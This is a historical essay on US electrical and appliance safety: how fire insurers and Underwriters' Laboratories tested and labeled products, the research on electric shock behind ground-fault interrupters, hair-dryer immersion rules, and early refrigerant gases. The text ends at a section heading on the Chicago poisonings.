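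Most electrical inspectors at the time worked for insurers. If an inspector found that a building broke the rules, the insurer could refuse to cover it or charge a higher rate until the owner had the wiring fixed. Morris Mead, who headed Pittsburgh's electrical bureau, told the conference that the underwriters had strong power in some places, but that in others the rules needed the force of law. Cities later adopted the Code as law. Brophy said that, in his experience in Boston, established contractors gave little trouble. The trouble came from people who did the work for less than it cost to do properly, told neither the insurers nor the city inspector, and tried to hide it afterwards.

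### Harm that fire insurers did not pay for

The insurers' methods worked best on fixed wiring in large buildings and badly on devices such as electric heating pads. The Bureau of Standards noted in 1918 that insurers merely discouraged people from using the pads.

An inspector could not know that a family would buy a pad months after the visit and keep it in a drawer. Inspecting houses for pads would also have cost too much. If pads caused a $1,000 fire each year in one of every 10,000 houses that had them, they would add only ten cents to the yearly cost of insuring each of those houses. Even a one-dollar visit would cost ten times as much. Testing pads before they were sold would be far cheaper, but a shop could still sell untested ones, and a fire insurer had no direct way to stop it.

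Electric shock was a more basic problem because fire policies covered buildings and their contents, not people. When a woman died with one hand on a faulty lamp and the other on a water tap, the house was undamaged and the fire insurer owed nothing. The insurer also owed nothing when a leaking gas heater poisoned a family in their sleep. Better insulation helped prevent both shocks and fires, since it kept current away from hands and woodwork. But fire insurers had little reason to pay for protection against the small currents that can kill without starting a fire.

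Life insurers did pay when a policyholder died, but Merrill pointed out in his 1916 letter that they had set up no laboratories to certify milk, spring water or food. He meant this as praise for the fire insurers, but it also shows that having to pay for a harm is not always enough to make an insurer investigate it. Life insurers paid for deaths from every cause, so a few electrocutions would hardly have changed their costs, and they could not inspect everything a policyholder might touch.

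Casualty insurers covered accidents, including many at work for which employers had to pay, and by 1923 Underwriters' Laboratories had a council for casualty work. Brearley describes tests of ladders and of safety equipment for workers. This fits the idea that testing focused on the harms insurers paid for, since no comparable insurer paid when someone got a shock in their own kitchen.

### Agreeing on rules and agreeing on prices

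A higher rate for bad wiring works as a penalty only if all the insurers in a town charge it. If one adds $5 and another does not, the owner can switch to the second company and leave the wiring as it is. Fire insurers therefore had a safety argument for setting rates together. But companies that agree on a rate for bad wiring can also agree to overcharge owners of houses with safe wiring, and customers cannot easily tell whether they are doing so.

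Several states passed laws against such agreements. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), federal prosecutors accused an association of nearly 200 fire insurers of fixing rates in six southern states and boycotting companies that would not join. The Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law could apply to insurance, which allowed the prosecution to go ahead. The next year, Congress largely returned regulation of insurance to the states but kept the federal ban on boycotts.

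Insurers can share a laboratory's report on a socket and still compete on premiums. But if every insurer relies on the same laboratory, a bad report can shut a manufacturer out of much of the market, and the manufacturer may sue. In 1916 Shallcross wanted to keep the National Board out of lawsuits and disputes like those that had already arisen over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill also wanted the laboratory to be more independent, because some outsiders thought it served the Board's interests. The Board and the laboratory separated their finances in 1917. After that, the laboratory depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged, and they had to pay whether the product passed or failed.

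## How a testing laboratory approved a product

By about 1920, manufacturers usually applied to Underwriters' Laboratories because customers were asking for the laboratory's label. Brearley describes an auction in Brooklyn early in 1922, where the auctioneer told electrical dealers that the laboratory had approved a case of receptacles, the fittings that lamps and plugs go into. The receptacles sold for $10 a hundred. The buyer then found that they were not on the laboratory's list, so the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was $4 a hundred.

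### A toaster for ten cents

Brearley quotes from the laboratory's report on an electric toaster cheap enough to sell for ten cents. The toaster was a sheet-metal frame with a few wires across the top to hold the bread, and below them a ribbon of resistance wire looped between two strips of asbestos board. Nothing covered the hot ribbon or shielded the table under it. It used 580 watts, slightly more than a six-pound iron.

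To have a device tested, a maker filed an application describing it. The laboratory replied with the number of samples it needed, usually one for a large machine and often many for a small one. Its engineers then checked whether the appliance suited its purpose, was strong enough to last and had sound insulation. They also checked whether it could overheat or arc. Arcing occurs when current jumps through the air, making a spark or flame hot enough to start a fire.

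The toaster did badly on insulation and heat. Loose strands of the supply cord could touch the frame and make it live. A cook who touched the frame and the water tap at the same time would then be in the same danger as the woman with the faulty brass lamp. For the heat test, the engineers set the toaster on a bare pine board and laid a square of asbestos sheet on top in place of bread. Flames enveloped the toaster in six minutes, and the asbestos could not have fueled them because it does not burn. Over 25 minutes of tests, the heat destroyed about two inches of the cord's insulation, so both bare wires could touch the frame.

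This test was close to ordinary use, since many kitchen tables were bare wood and a family's toast could easily take more than six minutes. The engineers usually went further and gave a device what Brearley calls the "worst treatment" test, which one engineer summed up as "We give it hell." They jammed motors with the current on to see whether anything nearby caught fire, and cut off the water to electric faucet heaters. They tied down the foot switch of a hot-air hand dryer for washrooms, as if someone had left a bucket on it, and found that the heat did not threaten anything nearby. They also tested what would happen if boys put marbles in the air outlet, as they were likely to do, and the maker changed the design as a result.

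In 1916 the average test took about a month, according to Underwriters Laboratories, though some took ten days and others six months. One maker sent a boy to the New York office with a fire door on his back and a message asking the engineers to hurry because a customer was waiting.

About half of the products passed. When one failed, the laboratory sent a detailed report to the maker and told nobody else. This probably encouraged firms to submit doubtful designs, since a failure would lose them the fee but not damage their reputation. The secrecy did not help people who already owned the product. For example, the ten-cent toaster had reached the market, but Brearley does not name its maker, so a reader with a similar toaster could not tell whether it was the kind that burned.

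### From a passing sample to a labeled product

If a better toaster passed the tests, the engineers sent their full report to the laboratory's Electrical Council, a panel of 48 people, mostly from insurance organizations and city governments. The members voted by letter on whether to list the product. The laboratory excluded anyone with a personal interest in the decision.

The councils were less independent than that rule suggests. Three of the seven people Brearley names on the council for burglar alarms and safes worked for the laboratory. The Electrical Council also included Dana Pierce, a vice-president of the laboratory, and B. H. Glover, one of its electrical engineers, though their two votes among 48 hardly mattered.

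After the vote, an engineer visited the factory to see whether it could make the toaster in quantity. The laboratory wrote a handbook on what a local inspector should examine in that product and how, and gave the maker a copy. The maker received labels only after the inspector had checked the first lot of toasters against the handbook. From then on, inspectors came regularly and sometimes without warning. For some products, including wire, the laboratory also tested samples that it bought in shops or took from buildings. Other products, such as acetylene generators and electric welding machines, did not carry this label, and the laboratory re-examined them once or more a year.

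The label service began in 1906. The laboratory issued 50 million labels in 1915 and was issuing 50 million a month by 1922, according to Brearley, or 1923, according to Underwriters Laboratories. These totals include labels on goods other than appliances. A single label could cover a hundred feet of cord, and match companies printed the label on their boxes. The laboratory ran 75 tests in 1895, and by the early 1920s it had reported on more than 35,000 makes and styles of electrical appliance.

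Brearley's best evidence for the factory visits comes from a manufacturer who used the label service in twelve plants. The manufacturer thought the visits were unnecessary because he had given his plants stricter rules than the laboratory's. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants ignored his testing instructions and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. Fixing everything took three years. Brearley presents this as a success, and finding the problem was one. But he does not mention any of the plants losing the label during those three years, so the laboratory may have been more patient with a large customer than its rules implied.

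### Why inspectors checked only some of the goods

Testing each design once and trusting the maker afterwards would have been cheap, but the twelve plants show what could go wrong. At the other extreme, the laboratory could have tested everything a factory made, as it did with every section of fire hose. A maker can still sell a good hose after a pressure test, but not a toaster that has been tested until it burns.

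The label service was a compromise in which the engineers did their harshest tests on the first samples and factory inspectors then made quicker checks on part of the output. In wire factories, for example, an inspector lowered many coils at once into a tank of water and applied 1,500 volts. If the insulation on any coil was cracked, current leaked through the crack and the water bubbled violently.

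Spot checks are better at catching a careless factory than an occasional bad toaster. Suppose that 2 percent of a factory's toasters have bad insulation and an inspector examines 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, so the inspector would usually miss the problem. If 10 percent of the toasters were bad, the inspector would miss it only about 12 percent of the time.

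Because each visit provided only a small sample, the laboratory added up the results of many visits. In industries with enough manufacturers, it gave demerits for each failure, with more for failures in important tests and an extra penalty when the failure rate passed a set level. For one test of roofing material, that level was 6 percent. A maker whose samples failed 5 percent of the time received 30 demerits, or six for each percentage point. At 7 percent, it received 48, six more than it would have at that rate. A maker with too many demerits got a telegram forbidding it to use the label until the laboratory had found the cause of the failures.

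Every maker also received a table of the whole industry's scores, with a code letter in place of each firm's name. A maker knew only its own letter, so it could see how it compared with its competitors but not which of them had scored badly. Customers did not receive the key to the letters either.

### Rules about construction and rules about results

A safety standard can specify how a product must be built or how it must perform. The laboratory's rules for ordinary house wire did both. The rubber around the copper had to be at least three sixty-fourths of an inch thick, which a factory inspector could check quickly with a gauge. The rubber also had to withstand stretching, and the laboratory measured how much current leaked through it when the wire was under water.

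Manufacturers used the word "rubber" for many different mixtures. Some insulated well and others were, in Brearley's words, "conspicuously unfit", but a buyer could not see the difference. A rule about thickness alone would have accepted a thick layer of bad rubber, while a rule about test results would reject it and still leave an inventor free to find a better material. But a rule about results covers only what the test can reproduce. Stretching new rubber for a minute does not show what years in a hot ceiling will do to it, which may be one reason the laboratory also analyzed the rubber chemically.

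New products had no construction rules because nobody had yet settled how to build them. By the early 1920s the laboratory had printed more than 500 pages of standards for wiring devices, but its rules for some new products were typewritten documents, with only five copies on file. Brearley jokes that there was also an unwritten volume "in the brains of the test engineers". These unwritten rules let the engineers assess a machine such as the hand dryer as soon as it appeared. But a maker could not know in advance what requirements his product would have to meet, and if the engineers were easier on a rival, he would have struggled to prove it.

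Once a product had passed, the maker could not change its construction, even to improve it, without consulting the laboratory. This was reasonable, since the engineers had tested only the original design, but it meant that a small improvement might not be worth the trouble of asking.

### Setting a pass mark without injury figures

The engineers had to set minimum requirements, such as how many times a switch should work before it wore out and how much voltage insulation should withstand. They could not work these out from the fire insurers' records, because the adjusters' forms gave the cause of each fire but did not show how the number of fires would change if switches lasted twice as long.

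The engineers based the switch test on estimated use in the home. A machine turned a switch on and off 6,000 times, about as many times as someone would by using one lamp every evening for 16 years. This took less than a day, so the test showed how well the moving parts wore but not what 16 years of dust and damp would do to them. The engineers tested wire with a large margin, using 1,500 volts in the factory tank, about 14 times the voltage of an ordinary house circuit.

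Merrill also asked manufacturers about their own tests and what they considered fair, which led to regular conferences with each industry. Manufacturers knew more than anyone about how their products failed, but they also had an interest in a minimum that their own goods already met. Brearley acknowledges that the label certified "definite and adequate standards", not the best quality a maker could achieve. Still, if about half of the products failed, the minimum cannot have been one that every manufacturer's goods already met.

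The worst-treatment tests avoided much of this difficulty. The engineers did not need national figures to find out whether a toaster could set fire to a table, because they could put it on a board and watch. The requirements of 6,000 operations and 1,500 volts were matters of judgment and might have been too low or higher than necessary. Only a later count of accidents could have shown which.

### The manufacturers paid

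The insurers had probably stopped paying most of the laboratory's running costs by 1917, when it separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters. In his correspondence with Shallcross, Merrill objected that press notices about the Board's "large annual contributions" did not agree with the published accounts. According to *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Arnold, 1942), a decision of the federal Board of Tax Appeals, the insurers had paid about $300,000 in all, mainly to set the laboratory up. In 1937 manufacturers paid the laboratory $1.82 million in fees, which after refunds made up about 99 percent of its income.

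A laboratory that depends on testing fees has a reason to be lenient, because a maker who expects to fail may go elsewhere or skip the test. The laboratory charged the fee whether a product passed or failed, so it did not have to pass a product to be paid for testing it. But it also sold labels, and only for products that passed, so it could still earn more from a pass than from a failure.

Brearley gives label prices from half a cent for a length of cord to $7.50 for a large fire extinguisher, and writes that a label rarely cost as much as 1 percent of the product's price. If a maker sold 100,000 toasters a year and paid two cents for each label, the laboratory would earn $2,000 every year by approving the toaster, but only one test fee by rejecting it. The rule about fees therefore dealt with only part of the conflict of interest.

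The laboratory's large number of customers was probably a better protection. In 1937 a toaster maker who paid $2,000 would have supplied about a tenth of 1 percent of its income. The laboratory could do without his business, but it depended on the trust of the insurers and city inspectors who made the label worth buying. The Brooklyn dealers bid $6 less per hundred for receptacles without that approval, which they would have had no reason to do if anyone could get it.

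The laboratory's trustees also had a reason to keep it strict. Of the 15, 13 were officers of fire insurance companies, and another managed the National Board. The insurers would have to pay for fires that a bad toaster caused. Manufacturers funded the laboratory but had no such control over it. This arrangement gave the laboratory much more reason to guard against fires than shocks.

The engineers' own honesty mattered too. One manufacturer, pleased that his device had passed, gave a thousand-dollar watch to each of the four engineers who had suggested improvements. They handed the watches to Merrill, who summoned the manufacturer to his office and, after a stormy hour, sent him away with all four. The story suggests that the engineers resisted bribery, but the laboratory owned the copyright to the book it comes from. The engineers had also helped to improve a device that they then judged,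 and people tend to judge their own advice leniently. Underwriters Laboratories' later history reports that the engineers took pride in not acting as consultants on failed products, but Brearley writes that hundreds of successful products owed much to their criticism before the formal tests. The council's review helped because most of its members had not worked on the design.

The laboratory claimed exemption from income tax for 1936 to 1938 as a charity. Arnold rejected the claim, and Minton (1943) upheld the tax on appeal in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*. Minton thought the laboratory served the insurers and the manufacturers who paid its "ample fees", and helped the public only incidentally. He noted that an ordinary buyer could not get a test under any circumstances. The laboratory's net income in 1937 was $183,339, about a tenth of what it took in.

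The ruling was about tax, and neither decision accused the laboratory of passing bad products. Minton accepted that the public got better goods than it would have had otherwise. An organization can test honestly for selfish reasons. On the whole, the safeguards seem to have worked against crude favoritism. But the evidence is thin, because most of it comes from the laboratory itself, which kept the failures private, so outsiders could not compare the products it rejected with those it passed.

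### Asbestos and counterfeit labels

A laboratory's fear of damaging its label's reputation protects buyers only from harms that someone can trace to an approved product. A fire often leaves a burnt appliance as evidence, but a disease that appears decades later is harder to trace. Merrill's first report was right that asbestos paper was fireproof. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, along with that of the National Board and other fire experts, helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining it, working with it or removing it. The laboratory says the material also saved many lives, which is plausible, but we cannot tell whether it saved more than it took without figures for both.

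The engineers were looking for fires and shocks, and their tests correctly showed that asbestos resists fire. But none of the five points they checked in an electrical appliance concerned what its materials did to the lungs. The ten-cent toaster contained two strips of asbestos board. The passages Brearley prints from the report list many hazards, but asbestos is not among them.

The value of the label also gave people a reason to fake it. In December 2011 American customs officers found counterfeit UL labels on lamps imported by GuildMaster, a Missouri company. The company pleaded guilty, according to *Missouri company pleads guilty to importing $1.8 million in products*, a notice from U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It had to give up 5,585 lamps worth about $1.8 million, or roughly $320 each, so the fake labels were not limited to the cheapest goods. A lamp with a false label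 may still be safe, but its buyer is relying on tests and factory visits that may never have happened.

According to the trade magazine EC&M, customs officers who suspect a label is counterfeit check with the laboratory and destroy the goods if it is. The laboratory has also required holographic labels, which are harder to copy, on 15 types of electrical products made in China. These measures depend on an officer opening the right shipment, because a shopper can check little more than whether a lamp has a label.

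## Building shock protection into the machine

A lamp that had passed every test could still kill someone years later, once its cord had worn through. In 1918 the Bureau of Standards dealt with this mainly by telling people to touch an electrical device with only one hand, keep away from taps and radiators, and stand on dry wood or rubber if the floor was damp. Over the next seventy years, engineers found ways to protect people who took none of these precautions.

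Safety engineers now usually try first to remove a hazard through design, then put a guard between people and whatever hazard remains, and rely on warnings only for the rest. A warning works only when the user knows it, remembers it and can act on it, while a guard also protects a tired adult or a small child.

Fuses went through this change fairly early. The Bureau had asked householders not to replace a blown fuse with a bigger one. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) reports that the 1940 National Electrical Code required new fuse holders to take only tamper-resistant fuses from November 1941. A holder for fuses of up to 15 amperes would not accept a larger fuse, and nobody could bridge it with a penny.

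Shock was harder to eliminate by design. The obvious method was to lower the voltage, and by 1918 toy transformers already reduced house current to 10 or 15 volts, which the Bureau considered ordinarily harmless. But at a tenth of the voltage, an appliance needs ten times the current to get the same power. An iron that drew 5 amperes at 110 volts would have needed 50 at 11 volts, and wires carrying that much current can start fires. Houses therefore kept a voltage that could kill, and engineers worked on guards against shock.

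### How little current it takes to kill

Most of the body's resistance to current is in the skin. The National Bureau of Standards' *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* (1976) gives 100,000 ohms or more for a square centimeter of dry skin, and perhaps 1 percent of that when the skin is wet or cut.

Current in amperes is voltage divided by resistance in ohms. On a 120-volt supply, a person with 100,000 ohms of resistance carries 1.2 milliamperes, or thousandths of an ampere, which an average man can just feel. With wet hands, the same person might have only 1,000 to 2,000 ohms and would carry 60 to 120 milliamperes, which can be fatal but is no more than a small night-light draws. It would take at least 125 times as much current to blow a 15-ampere fuse.

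Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, spent decades measuring how electric currents affect people. In *Electric shock* (1941), Dalziel, Lagen and Thurston reviewed earlier research and found very little about currents too small to knock a person out. Research on these smaller currents had become more pressing because farms and shops were starting to use devices with exposed live parts, such as electric fences, cattle prods and insect traps.

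*History of the GFCI* describes how Dalziel measured the largest current at which people could still let go of a wire. Volunteers who had passed a medical examination held a bare copper wire in one hand and put the other on a brass plate. Dalziel passed a current through them and asked them to drop the wire, then repeated this with more current. When a volunteer could no longer bear to keep a hand on the plate, assistants held it there. The test ended when the volunteer could not drop the wire.

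People lose control because the current makes the forearm muscles contract. According to the medical review *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*, the muscles that close the hand are stronger than those that open it, so the hand grips the wire.

Dalziel tested 134 men and 28 women to find the highest current at which a person could still let go of a live conductor. The average was 16 milliamperes for the men and 10.5 for the women, according to Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969).

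Dalziel and Lee (1968) set the safety limit at the current that 99.5 percent of people could let go of, which they put at 9 milliamperes for men and 6 for women. A limit set at the average let-go current would leave about half of all people unable to let go. The figures are less exact than they look because each group of volunteers had fewer than 200 people, so Dalziel must have extrapolated beyond the weakest people he tested. He also chose healthy subjects, and he could not get reliable figures for children. The Bureau of Standards was nevertheless giving householders the same two limits by 1948, adding that children's were somewhat lower.

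American engineers later built a protective switch that operates at 5 milliamperes, just under the let-go limit for women. They had already been using 5 milliamperes as a safety limit before Dalziel began his experiments. His results gave them a good reason to keep it, since nearly any healthy adult can let go at that level.

At 20 to 40 milliamperes across the chest, breathing may stop for as long as the current flows. Larger currents can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the fibers of the heart muscle twitch separately and the heart stops pumping. Fibrillation almost never ends without treatment. Nobody could test this on people, so Dalziel and Lee relied on experiments with hundreds of dogs, pigs, sheep and calves. They found that the smallest current that causes fibrillation rises with body weight and falls with the square root of the shock's duration.

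For a normal adult, they thought fibrillation unlikely below about 58 milliamperes in a four-second shock. By the square-root rule, the limit for one second is twice that, or 116 milliamperes. The person with wet hands would pass the limit after 0.9 seconds at 120 milliamperes and after 3.7 seconds at 60. Someone whose hand had closed on a faulty lamp would be unlikely to get free in time, and a child would be in danger sooner.

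### Insulation and the third wire

Insulation is the oldest guard against shock, and it works until it cracks, gets wet or wears away. Cords are the weakest place because people bend and drag them. Grounding is a second guard if the insulation fails inside a metal appliance. A third wire in the cord connects the metal case to the earth. If a live wire touches the case, a large current flows through the third wire and blows the fuse, so the case does not stay live.

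Such cords were still rare in 1918. They were available by 1948, but they needed a special outlet that most homes lacked, though many factories had it. The Bureau advised owners of portable washing machines to run their own wire from the frame to a cold-water pipe.

The National Electrical Code required grounded outlets in laundries from 1947. It added outdoor outlets and garages in 1956, and basements, workshops and the area around kitchen sinks in 1959. In 1962 it extended the rule to all ordinary household circuits in new wiring. *Sometimes It Pays To Complain* (Ode, 2020) attributes the 1962 change to complaints about washing machines. Rubber hoses insulated the machine's metal body from the water pipes, so a small charge could build up between them, and people who reached across the machine to turn on the water got a shock. Manufacturers began to supply a metal strap connecting the machine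 to the pipe, but a fault in the motor could then make the pipe live. These complaints may explain why the rule became general in 1962, but they don't explain why it started in laundries fifteen years earlier.

The new rule covered outlets but did not require people to use grounded portable equipment with them, according to the 1962 wording quoted by the electrical contractor Al Hildenbrand in *Question over old outlets*. It also did not apply to existing houses. The National Bureau of Standards reported that only about 15 percent of homes built before 1970 had outlets that accepted a plug with a grounding prong.

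Even where the outlet was right, the protection often failed without anyone noticing, because an appliance works just as well when its ground wire is broken. In a study by Underwriters' Laboratories, only 13 percent of American power tools were properly grounded. Inspectors at hospitals checked 45 adapters that fit three-pronged plugs into old outlets and found a broken ground wire in 30.

A badly repaired grounding wire can be worse than none. Of 88 electrocutions that officials investigated in Australia, 21 happened after someone connected the ground wire to the wrong terminal, which can make the whole metal case live. Grounding also gives people more grounded metal to touch while holding something faulty, and it does not protect anyone who touches a bare live wire.

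A polarized plug has one blade wider than the other, so it fits the outlet only one way. This lets the manufacturer put the switch on the live wire. With a plug whose blades are of equal width, the switch may end up on the return wire, and the inside of the appliance then stays live even when it is off. The polarized plug does not prevent this if an electrician has wired the outlet backwards, and the wire leading to the switch is live whenever the appliance is plugged in.

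Double insulation avoids the need for a third wire by putting a second, separate layer of insulation around the live parts, often with a plastic case. The Code allowed some double-insulated tools and appliances to go without grounding. They have a good record, but water can get past both layers. Dalziel knew of two or three people who died after dropping a double-insulated shaver into a basin or toilet and reaching in for it before unplugging it.

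### A switch that detects a leak

The ground-fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI, compares the current going out to an appliance with the current coming back. Both wires pass through a small ring-shaped transformer. Normally the two currents are equal and their magnetic effects cancel. If 100 milliamperes return through a person and the earth instead, the difference between the two currents produces a voltage in another coil on the ring. An electronic circuit detects the voltage and opens a switch to cut the power.

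The interrupter shortens the shock but does not reduce the current, so the person still feels it. Underwriters' Laboratories allows the interrupter at most (20/I)^1.43 seconds to cut off the current, where I is the current in milliamperes. At 60 milliamperes the limit is 0.21 seconds, while fibrillation becomes a danger for an adult after 3.7 seconds. At 120 milliamperes the limit is 0.08 seconds, and the danger begins after 0.9 seconds.

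Archer Gordon, a researcher at a California instrument company, gave anesthetized dogs 2,400 shocks through interrupters on a 120-volt supply. None of the 1,600 shocks from paw to paw caused fibrillation, but 36 of the 800 shocks between electrodes on opposite sides of the chest did. In his account of the tests, Dalziel dismissed those cases because people rarely receive a shock that way. His reasoning seems fair for someone holding a lamp, and dogs weigh less than most people, but the result shows that the interrupters' protection is not absolute.

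The interrupter also fails to protect someone who touches both wires at once while standing on a dry floor. The current goes out through one wire and back through the other, so the two currents match and the interrupter doesn't cut the power.

Power companies had been using similar switches on high-voltage lines since the 1920s, but one on a 200-ampere line might trip only when 20 to 40 amperes leaked. German engineers later lowered the threshold to about half an ampere for factory equipment, and French and Austrian engineers lowered it to 25 to 30 milliamperes around 1960. Dalziel's transistorized version, which tripped at 5 milliamperes, followed in the early 1960s.

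### From the swimming pool to the kitchen

The 1968 Code was the first to mention interrupters, recommending them for outlets near swimming pools. The 1971 Code required them there and gave builders until January 1973 to start fitting them to outdoor outlets at homes. The delay was probably sensible because, according to *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, an interrupter built into an ordinary outlet did not go on sale until 1972.

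The Code then extended the rule to other places where people handle appliances near water or stand on damp floors. The dates below come from *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, published by the electrical safety foundation ESFI, and from the contractors' association IEC.

| Edition of the Code | New places in homes that needed an interrupter |
| --- | --- |
| 1971 | Outdoor outlets |
| 1975 | Bathrooms |
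| 1978 | Garages |
| 1987 | Kitchen counters within six feet of the sink, and at least one basement outlet |
| 1990 | Crawl spaces |
| 1993 | Within six feet of a wet-bar sink |
| 1996 | All kitchen counters |
| 2005 | Within six feet of laundry and utility sinks |
| 2011 | Within six feet of any sink |

Kitchens did not get this protection until about 25 years after the device first went on sale, although the Bureau had warned people in 1918 to keep away from the kitchen sink and range while holding a cord.

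### Why it took so long

Price was one reason. In the mid-1970s an interrupter for an outlet or a fuse panel listed at $40 to $50 or more, and a portable one cost over twice as much. In 1989 CPSC's *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution* estimated that interrupters could save some 200 lives a year. Fitting one $40 interrupter in each of about 70 million American households would have cost $2.8 billion, or $700,000 per life saved if it prevented 200 deaths a year for twenty years. The actual cost would have been higher, because most homes needed several. It was easier to justify in a new house, where an electrician was already fitting the outlets, and in the rooms where a shock was most likely.

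Interrupters also cut off the power when nobody was in danger. All wiring and appliances leak a little current, and an interrupter responds to the total. A 1969 American standard limited leakage from portable appliances to half a milliampere each, so ten of them on one circuit could trip the interrupter. Some older appliances had been built to a 5-milliampere limit, and one opponent of the rules claimed that certain dishwashers and frost-free refrigerators leaked as much as 100 milliamperes.

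Underwriters' Laboratories tested 100 interrupters around the United States for eighteen months. Of the 82 times they tripped, 46 appeared to be caused by real faults, 26 seemed to be due to thunderstorms, and ten had no known cause. An owner could therefore expect a needless trip about once every four years, which is a bigger nuisance for a freezer full of food than for a hair dryer.

South African sellers had already withdrawn interrupters set at 5 milliamperes because they tripped too often, and the country's standards bureau accepted a setting of 20 milliamperes after a three-year investigation. France reported good results with 40,000 units set at 30 milliamperes. These settings would still have saved the person with wet hands, who had at least 60 milliamperes flowing through the body, but they would not have freed someone stuck to a wire at 15. Even so, a less sensitive interrupter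 could save more lives in houses with leaky wiring, because an owner tired of false trips may remove a sensitive one.

The two sides in the American debate also disagreed about how many deaths could be prevented. At federal hearings about construction sites, supporters cited 52 deaths between January 1970 and September 1974 that interrupters could have stopped. An insurance plan for New York electrical employers, which covered about 22 million hours of work a year, reported no record of such an accident. The two claims are compatible, because 22 million hours is the work of about 11,000 full-time workers, and 52 deaths is about 11 a year nationwide. A group that small could easily go for decades without such a death.

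Old houses were the largest gap. The Code applied to new wiring, and officials made little effort to require interrupters in existing homes, although worn insulation probably made those homes more dangerous. That insulation also leaked more current, which would have caused more false trips. In the 1970s, Underwriters' Laboratories also restricted the common type of interrupter to circuits with a grounding wire, which most old houses lacked. Some engineers disagreed, because an interrupter does not need that wire to detect a leak. The Code now allows an interrupter to replace an old ungrounded outlet if the installer labels it "No equipment ground". But homeowners do not have to use one. In Virginia, the City of Fairfax's *Replacing Receptacles in Your House* tells them that they may replace a broken two-prong outlet with another two-prong outlet without a permit.

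Interrupters can also fail, so each has a test button, and the laboratory's instructions told owners to press it every month. Part of the protection therefore still depended on owners following this instruction, which the National Bureau of Standards thought nobody could enforce in homes.

### The hair dryer in the bath

In the early 1980s about 18 people a year died in the United States after a hair dryer fell into water or someone pulled it in, according to the CPSC. Pollitzer (2011), in *Substantial Product Hazard List*, explains that a dryer usually contains a coil of bare live wire, which the maker cannot seal off from water because a fan has to blow air across it. A plugged-in dryer is dangerous in water even when it is switched off, because part of it stays live.

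The first remedy was to change the warning labels on dryers. Underwriters' Laboratories revised the warnings it required after the CPSC sent it reports of deaths and injuries, which the CPSC attributed to consumer misuse. The two organizations also told the public that a plugged-in dryer could kill even when not in use.

People kept dying. CPSC's *Hazardous Hair Dryers Recalled* describes investigated cases in which a parent briefly left children alone in the bath and returned to find that one had brought a dryer into the water to play with. In 1990 CPSC's *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* reported that about ten of the deaths were of children under ten. A label could not protect a child too young to read it, and it helped a parent only if the parent never forgot about the dryer.

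From October 1987 the laboratory's standard required dryers to protect people in the water, but only when the switch was off. This covered a dryer that slid from a shelf into the bath but not one that a child had turned on. CPSC staff studied how small children behaved and estimated that about eight children under ten would still die each year. On their recommendation, the laboratory required protection with the switch in either position from January 1991.

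Manufacturers usually protect hair dryer users from shock with a block-shaped plug that contains a type of circuit interrupter, as CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* describes. Older homes may not have interrupters in their outlets, according to UL Standards & Engagement, but a dryer with one in its plug carries the protection wherever it is used. This did not protect people using the roughly 80 million dryers made before October 1987, but people replace a hair dryer much sooner than they rewire a house.

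Pollitzer's figures show 91 reported deaths from 1984 to 1990, 12 from 1991 to 1997, and one from 1998 to 2004. Bathrooms were getting interrupters over the same period, so the new plugs may not explain the whole decline. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) used a statistical model of deaths from 1980 to 2007 that accounted for the interrupters and the number of dryers in use. It estimated that the requirements cut the death rate by 96.6 percent, with an uncertainty range of 90.8 to 98.8 percent, and prevented about 280 deaths from 1987 onward. That is about 13 a year, which is plausible given that 18 people a year were dying in the early 1980s. Greater public awareness may explain some of the fall, but many people had still died each year despite earlier warnings.

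By 2011 more than 95 percent of the hair dryers on sale met the standard, and the CPSC adopted a rule that let it recall any dryer without the protection. The cut-off does not prevent a fire when someone leaves a dryer running on dry furniture. Two people died in 2008 after a dryer set fire to a couch, and two more in 2010 after one set fire to a mattress.

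## Replacing the poisonous gases in refrigerators

In the 1920s, most household refrigerators cooled food with a poisonous gas that could leak through a worn seal or a cracked pipe and kill a family. Fuses and ground wires did nothing to stop these leaks. Manufacturers spent years defending the poisonous gases before they eventually removed the hazard by switching to a different gas.

### Why the pipes held poison

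Liquids absorb heat when they evaporate, which is why wet skin feels cold in a wind. A compressor refrigerator uses this effect by evaporating the same small supply of fluid, the refrigerant, again and again. A motor-driven pump, the compressor, squeezes the refrigerant gas, which heats it. The hot gas flows through a coil outside the cabinet, gives up heat to the room and turns into a liquid. A valve lets the liquid into a low-pressure coil inside the cabinet, where it boils and absorbs heat from the food. The compressor then draws the gas back in.

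A good refrigerant therefore boils at a low temperature but turns back into a liquid in a warm kitchen without very high pressure. *Refrigerants* (1927), a chapter of an engineering treatise on household machines, lists 14 desirable properties, and harmlessness to health is part of the tenth. At 86 degrees Fahrenheit, sulfur dioxide becomes liquid at about 52 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, methyl chloride at 81 and ammonia at 155. Carbon dioxide is much safer to breathe but needs 1,024 pounds, so it required very strong pipes.

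Pressure also determined how a machine could get rid of its heat. Air-cooled household models were simpler and cheaper to install, but the treatise put the practical limit for air cooling at a pressure of about 150 pounds, and ammonia's was slightly higher. Ammonia remained the usual choice for large commercial plants, which could use cooling water, while sulfur dioxide was used in more than three-quarters of the roughly 500,000 household machines in the United States.

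Sulfur dioxide leaks were also easy to find, because a mechanic who held ammonia water near a leaking joint saw dense white smoke. But if moisture got into the pipes, the gas formed an acid that could jam the pistons. Methyl chloride appealed to some manufacturers because it did not corrode any of the usual metals.

The treatise also ranked six gases from least to most dangerous to breathe in small amounts, based on how much of each people could breathe for a long time without discomfort. Carbon dioxide came first, methyl chloride third and sulfur dioxide last. Sulfur dioxide stings the nose and throat, so people notice a leak and leave the room. Methyl chloride ranked well because people could breathe it comfortably, but with only a faint smell and no discomfort, they had little reason to leave during a leak.

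### The Chicago poisonings

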